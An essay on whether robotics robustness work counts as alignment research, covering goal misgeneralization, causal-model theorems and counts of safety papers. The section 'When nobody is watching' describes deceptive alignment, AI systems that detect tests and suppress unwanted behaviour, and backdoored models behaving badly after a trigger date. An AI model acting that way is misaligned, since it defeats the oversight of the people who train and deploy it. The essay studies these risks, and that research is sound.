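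A small example gives an idea of the proof. Suppose a curtain hides both shelves and the arm has time to reach for only one. The cup is normally on the left with probability x, but with probability q somebody has moved it to the right. The arm knows q, and the observer doesn't know x. An arm that always makes the better choice reaches left as long as

(1 − q) x > ½

and switches to the right when q passes 1 − 1/(2x). If the observer sees it switch at q = 0.375, x must be 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this kind of test with many combinations of interventions until it has recovered the whole model.

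An arm that always reaches left never switches, so it would fail the test. This is the most encouraging part of the result for robots, because the shifts in the theorem can include moving objects, and a policy that ignores where the cup has gone could not keep its regret low under all of them.

However, Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function (the score the agent should maximize) is known, and they exclude shifts that change it. They also measure robustness by regret on that utility, so an agent that meets the condition already behaves as if it had the right goal. Their theorem shows that good performance requires knowledge of the world, but it doesn't show that an agent with this knowledge will have a good goal.

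They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility that depends on the modelled variables. The knowledge that lets an arm find the cup anywhere would equally help it hide the cup or knock it off the shelf.

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires robustness to a very large set of shifts, covering interventions on every relevant variable in the environment and all mixtures of those interventions. They expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes most of what robots do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that change their environment, such as an industrial robot that uses tools and transforms products.

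Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows why a narrow set of tests implies so little. His results need only low regret on average, which is closer to what domain randomization aims for. They start from a choice between two options with success probabilities u₁ and u₂. If w is the probability that the agent picks the worse one, its regret as a share of the best achievable score is

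w · |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂)

Suppose the options are "go to the cup" and "go to the left shelf". When the cup is on the left, both succeed equally often. A slippery gripper might lower both success rates from 0.99 to 0.90, but the difference between them is still zero, so the regret is zero whatever w is. When the cup is on the right, u₂ is zero and the regret equals w. Testing a million combinations of friction and lighting with the cup on the left therefore puts no limit on w, but testing with the cup on the right does. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". The minimax regret theorem described earlier has the same limit, since its adversary has to be able to move the cup.

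### The case for separating them

Alignment researchers have argued since 2019 that robustness should be measured on two axes, an idea they call "2-D robustness". One axis is how well a system's capabilities survive a distribution shift, and the other is how well its goal does. A more robust goal is always an improvement, but more robust capabilities are an improvement only if the goal is right. If the goal is wrong, it may be better for the system to become confused in a new situation than to remain competent.

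*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies this to agents that plan with two learned models. One predicts what each action will lead to, and the other predicts how much reward the result will earn. If the reward model is biased, say towards the left shelf, then improving the first model makes the agent plan "more competently towards the wrong goal". Work that normally improves generalization could then be useless or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that advances in capability could let AI systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively.

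One experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to showing this. An agent received reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it drove them extinct. As with the shield-collecting agent, the agent's own skill brought about the distinguishing situation.

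### When does more skill make things worse?

Ngo and colleagues say only that better capabilities *could* make matters worse, and a rough calculation shows when they would. Let c be the probability that a policy acts competently in a new situation and g the probability that its goal there is wrong. Competent pursuit of the right goal brings a benefit B, competent pursuit of the wrong goal does harm H, and incompetence does harm A. The expected value is

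c [(1 − g) B − g H] − (1 − c) A

and raising c lowers it only if

g H > (1 − g) B + A

With g = 0.1, B = 1 and A = 0.5, the inequality holds only if H exceeds 14. An arm that grasps air on the left shelf does almost no harm, so making it more skilful is still worthwhile. A may be large for a heavy machine that could injure people nearby if it fumbles, which makes skill more valuable. The inequality is easier to satisfy for a system that can spend money, write software or resist being switched off, because it could do far more harm by pursuing a wrong goal than good by pursuing the right one.

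The calculation treats g as fixed, but varied training that includes distinguishing situations may raise c and lower g together, in which case there is no conflict.

A different challenge comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who question whether capable systems will mostly fail by pursuing wrong goals at all. They ran language models on the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

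error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. An arm that reaches for the left shelf in all 30 runs has only bias, while one that misses in a different direction each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific questions, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers predict that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

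This is a useful warning against assuming that incompetent failures will disappear as models improve. But bias does not imply a wrong goal. If an arm's camera is mounted three centimetres too far to the left, the arm will miss the cup in the same way every time, even though its goal is correct. The variance share also doesn't measure how much damage each error does, and the larger models had lower total error. All these models date from 2025, so the pattern may have changed since.

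### Can a policy be divided into skills and goals?

Both sides assume that an observer can tell a policy's skills from its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine the division. They describe an agent as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. Any policy then fits several absurd descriptions. For the arm that reaches left, these include:

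- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward, combined with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the arm happens to do;
- a planner that always takes the *least* rewarding action, combined with the negative of that reward.

Watching the arm in more rooms doesn't help, because each description can be extended to fit what it does there. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd descriptions are among the simplest, and that any sensible description has an alternative of about the same complexity with exactly the opposite reward. They were writing about inferring what people want, but their proof applies to any policy.

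*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) adds that observers have to choose how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering fits the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behaviour. The paper concludes that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective fact about the system.

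These objections rule out inferring a robot's goal from its movements alone. But engineers can learn more than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, who knows the policy's complete behavior but nothing about how it works or learns. Engineers can retrain a policy briefly and see how fast it improves, or disable one route through its network, as researchers did with π0.5. They still need assumptions, such as that a policy that succeeds after two extra demonstrations already had most of the skill. Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

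A measure of goal-directedness can also limit which goals count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tests how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it maximizes some utility. Every policy maximizes some utility if the utility can reward the policy's own actions, so the measure only allows utilities that depend on other things, such as where the cup ends up.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what its capabilities would allow. An agent scores 1 if it fully uses its relevant capabilities and 0 if it does no better than random. Suppose two robot arms each fetch the cup in 10% of new rooms, and an arm moving at random never fetches it. Separate tests of gripping and reaching show that the first arm's skills would allow 10% and the second's 90%. On a linear scale, the first arm scores 0.10/0.10 = 1 and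 the second 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. The first arm needs practice at gripping, while the second needs a different goal or at least a reason to use its skills. The score wouldn't show what the second arm was pursuing instead, and it depends on testing the right skills.

Some policies will still fall between the two categories. Once the monsters were gone, Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent gathered more shields than a correctly trained agent but fewer than one that pursued only shields. The distinction is still useful, because engineers can ask which repair would improve the policy's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is compatible with this, since a description can predict a policy's behaviour well without being the only correct one.

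### When nobody is watching

The distinction matters most for the shift from supervised to unsupervised operation. During training and trials, people watch a system, correct it and can switch it off. Later they watch it less or stop watching it.

The simplest version of goal misgeneralization is an ordinary proxy goal. Suppose a hospital delivery robot trains in simulated corridors that always have a member of staff in them. It gets correct feedback and slows down at blind corners in training. It might have learned to do this at every blind corner, or only when it can see a person. In an empty corridor at night, the second policy would take the corner at full speed, even though somebody might be coming the other way. Removing the staff from some of the simulated corridors would reveal this problem, but varying the floor's friction, the wall colours and the lighting would not.

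That remedy may not work for a system that can reason about its own training. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has a wrong goal, plans far ahead and knows that people will change it or decline to deploy it if it misbehaves. Its best plan is to behave well until training ends, which they call deceptive alignment. Shah and colleagues note that such a system would behave exactly like one with the intended goal throughout training, so extra training scenes can't distinguish the two.

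Engineers can simulate an empty corridor, but the robot's score there still changes its policy. Without that change, it would learn nothing from the episode. Training can therefore include situations that look unsupervised, but not ones where the system's behaviour has no consequences for it. Whether the simulated situations work as substitutes depends on whether the system can tell the difference.

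Some systems can detect differences of this kind. Ngo and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when researchers were testing them and to suppress the unwanted behaviour until the test ended. In their own experiment, GPT-4 judged with perfect accuracy whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, sometimes by noticing that a person had changed jobs. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, that behaviour often survived safety training. This shows that such a policy can persist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. None of these examples involves robots.

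Wide randomization might help by making the real corridor look like just another simulated one, so that the robot would have less evidence that it had left simulation. But this hides the shift instead of giving the robot practice in it, and it would stop working once the robot saw something that revealed the difference, such as a wall calendar showing a date after its training had ended.

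## Should robotics robustness work count as alignment research?

Robotics robustness work can reasonably count as safety research, but much of it never tests which goal a policy has learned, so it shouldn't all count as alignment research. The label matters because people use counts of research to decide what to fund and what to work on. Roboticists might have solved goal misgeneralization anyway by trying to build robots that work, in which case safety-motivated researchers who study it add little except perhaps an earlier solution. Otherwise, counting every robustness paper as alignment research makes the problem look less neglected than it is.

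Commercial pressure probably leads companies to fix some wrong goals. A customer who asks for the left cup and gets the middle one will complain, and researchers documented such shortcuts in 2026 and proposed remedies. The pressure is weaker when the wrong goal rarely causes visible errors. A hospital robot that slows down at blind corners only when it sees a person could work for months without a complaint.

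### How published counts treat robustness

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) counted papers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched a map that groups papers by their citations for safety-related terms, then read samples of titles and abstracts to decide which groups to keep. They kept eight groups, which contained 15,197 papers and covered robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and reward learning (having a system infer what people want from it).

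Robustness accounted for 6,154 papers, so leaving it out reduces the total by 40%, to 9,043. But few of the robustness papers resemble sim-to-real work. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A typical one is a stop sign with small stickers that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because so many areas of machine learning use the term, so their count probably misses most papers on domain randomization.

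Robots appear in the count mainly under reward learning, whose three groups contain 4,039 papers. Toner and Acharya suspect that this area fits less well under "AI safety", because much of the work seems to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Excluding robustness and reward learning leaves 5,004 papers, all in the interpretability groups.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This explicitly includes generalization, distribution shift and alignment with human values, but excludes work that only makes AI more accurate in general. A paper on domain randomization might qualify because it deals with distribution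 shift, but ETO considers papers less likely to qualify if they rely on better benchmark scores to show their value.

Under this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO identifies the articles with a trained classifier and warns that the totals are estimates. About 30% of the articles, or 13,500, had American authors. Yet the more recent table in ETO's *AI safety* lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. Because the field was growing, the later period should have contained more, so ETO probably changed its data or classifier in between.

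*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a narrower definition. The researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019, and it identified 2,328 as safety papers. These include 298 on adversarial robustness, but papers on general reliability were put in a separate class outside safety. The count also misses robotics papers that appeared elsewhere, such as Mehta and colleagues' *Active Domain Randomization*, presented at a robotics conference.

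| Count | Safety papers | Of which robustness | Total without robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | 6,154 | 9,043 |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Included, with no separate figure | Unknown |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 | 298 (adversarial only) | 2,030 |

None of these counts has a category for goal misgeneralization. The 2026 count sorts safety papers into 17 topics, including scheming and AI welfare, but a paper on wrong goals would have to go under something like "alignment training". A funder therefore can't use any of the totals, whether or not they include robustness, to judge how much attention goal misgeneralization gets.

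### Critch's doubts about robustness

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much the work helps. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated research areas by how much they help with "existential safety", meaning preventing AI from causing harm at least as bad as human extinction. He gave out-of-distribution robustness, the study of systems in conditions unlike their training, 1 out of 10.

Critch expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to deploy more AI sooner, and he thought researchers in the area seldom considered the effects on society. He also expected the area to get plenty of attention without help from people worried about extinction, because companies need reliable products. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. But he thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, and he gave the AI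 safety field part of the credit for the improvement since 2015.

Critch's prediction about earlier deployment depends on how companies decide that a product is ready. Suppose a warehouse will buy a robot arm as soon as it fetches 99% of cups. Better robustness research brings the purchase forward, but the arm still fails 1% of the time. Critch thought deployment works roughly this way. A critic replied that buyers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If the warehouse would accept a slower arm that drops fewer cups, better research would also make the arms in use more reliable.

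Critch's worry also applies to robots that learn the wrong goal. If the warehouse tests arms only with cups on the left shelf, robustness research could help an arm that reaches left wherever the cup is pass the test sooner.

His score doesn't settle whether robustness is alignment research, because he also gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which aims to have AI systems learn what people want and is alignment research by almost any definition. He was concerned more broadly that aligning one system with one person doesn't address the problems that arise among many people and many systems.

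His distinction between two meanings of alignment is more useful here. A system can be called aligned because it *tries* to do what somebody wants or because it *succeeds*. An arm that fumbles the cup is trying, so research on better gripping is alignment research only if alignment means success. An arm that reaches for the empty left shelf is not aligned in either sense.

### From random textures to wrong goals

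Robotics and safety research each contributed to one remedy for goal misgeneralization. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures for training. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. Their stated motive was to speed up robotics research by making data easier to obtain.

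Dennis and colleagues built on this kind of work in 2020 when they introduced unsupervised environment design. They describe domain randomization as an existing way to choose training environments, and cite the robot hand that turned a block as evidence that it works. One of them, Sergey Levine, had already used it with Sadeghi to generate simulated hallways for training drones to fly indoors, which Muratore and colleagues include among their illustrated examples.

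Safety had also become a concern by this point. The paper's co-authors included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, and Critch, who gave robustness 1 out of 10 that same year. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported the work with a gift. Most of the paper is about learning complex tasks and transferring to new environments. But in its broader impact statement, Dennis and colleagues write that many risks come from AI systems acting unexpectedly in situations their designers hadn't considered. They hoped that automatically generated environments would reveal such cases before deployment.

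Part of the mathematics already existed too. Dennis and colleagues proved that if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimizing worst-case regret selects such a policy. That policy couldn't reach for the left shelf when the cup was on the right. They presented this as a result about completing tasks and did not discuss proxy goals.

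In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Michael Dennis and colleagues, connected environment design to goals. Its baseline is domain randomization, credited to Tobin and colleagues, and its examples of goal misgeneralization come from Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that people had promoted environment design as a way to learn from less experience and to make capabilities generalize. They added a definition of the situations that distinguish two goals, theorems about when a wrong goal can survive training, and experiments that scored each policy on both the intended goal and the proxy.

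Robotics supplied the practice of training in many simulated variants and evidence that it works on real machines. It also helped supply simulators in which training can include situations where the intended goal and an unintended one lead to different behavior. Safety-motivated researchers asked what goal a policy pursues when the situation changes, and measured it. The idea of minimizing regret came from decision theory rather than robotics.

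Environment design was available for more than four years before Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it against goal misgeneralization, and many of the people who developed it during that time were trying to make agents more robust. This history can't show what roboticists would have done on their own, but it suggests that better robustness methods don't automatically get applied to goals. The 2026 studies of robot shortcuts are evidence against this, because they measured which object a robot went for without presenting this as research on goal misgeneralization.

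### What roboticists accept as evidence of safety

Some roboticists now distinguish doing a task well from doing it safely. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that handle objects in tasks with many steps, counts robustness as evidence of safety only when a study ties it to reducing a hazard, avoiding an unsafe state or keeping a failure from spreading. A robot can act unsafely while completing its task, and a mistake about the goal may cause no visible trouble until several steps later.

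They apply the same rule to alignment, so they wouldn't count an experiment in which an agent misses a coin as safety evidence, because nobody gets hurt. This rule is sensible for certifying a robot, but it would exclude most of what researchers know about goal misgeneralization, which comes from games and mazes.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from hazards that depend on the situation and from deliberate misuse or attacks. They define alignment as whether a robot *should* do something in the eyes of the people concerned, rather than whether it *could*. Their account of misalignment includes robots that do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. An arm that fetches every cup in training by reaching left is a similar case. They also invite alignment researchers to work on robots.

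Their category doesn't exactly match goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes it. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this could be a capability failure if the robot can't control its grip well enough. If training rewarded every successful pickup, even when the chips were crushed, the reward was at fault. A count of papers on "robot misalignment" would therefore include work on several problems that need different remedies.

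### A criterion for counting papers

A more specific rule would count an experimental paper as work on goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions:

- The researchers vary a feature that could separate the intended goal from a proxy goal, such as which shelf the cup is on.
- They measure which goal the policy pursues, for instance by recording where the arm goes when it doesn't fetch the cup.

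The rule does not depend on who paid for the work, why the researchers did it or what they call it. The table shows the rule applied to the three papers in the history above.

| Paper | Varies a goal-relevant feature? | Measures the goal pursued? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin and colleagues | Not with random textures, which change how objects look but not which one to grasp | No, it measures location error and grasping | No |
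| Dennis and colleagues | Yes, the goal's position varies | No, it measures how often agents reach the goal | No |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Yes, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner | Yes, it also scores policies on the proxy goal | Yes |

Dennis and colleagues' paper comes closest to the boundary. They tested their agents in mazes that a person had designed to be difficult. In the two hardest, agents trained with the PAIRED algorithm reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never reached it. The agents that failed may have got lost or headed competently for the wrong place. Getting lost seems more likely, because each agent could see only a small area around itself and the goal's location had varied throughout training. A record of where the agents went would have shown which happened.

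The second condition is a little strict. A high success rate can rule out a particular proxy goal if a policy pursuing that goal would have failed the same test, as in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment. But this works only for proxy goals that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't help explain the failed trials.

The rule also needs an exception for theory, because a proof about which goals training can produce is relevant even though it involves no measurements. The rule covers only goal misgeneralization, so a paper that fails it might still be another kind of alignment research, such as work on giving an AI system better feedback.

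### The case for a broader count

The rule would exclude both earlier papers that led to the 2025 result, so a funder who applied it in 2017 and 2020 would have funded neither domain randomization nor environment design. A broader count gives a better estimate of how much useful work exists, as opposed to how many people are studying wrong goals directly.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes a similar argument about the field as a whole. It responds to low estimates of the effort going into AI safety, such as one from 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on it. It estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement does, to within an order of magnitude. The calculations are rough, and the author is confident that this contribution is substantial but not about the numbers.

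More recent figures also suggest that a count based on motive or funding would miss many safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a link to a tracked safety organization or funder for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. The search misses some links, but most of the growth in safety papers has evidently come from people outside those organizations.

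Another, more direct argument for including robustness is that developers rarely release a system they have seen misbehave in training, so when it misbehaves later, a difference between training and use is often part of the cause. Robustness researchers study those differences. Their work can prevent injuries from a fumbling machine whatever its goal, which is a good reason to call it safety research. It also produces simulators and training methods that others can use to test goals.
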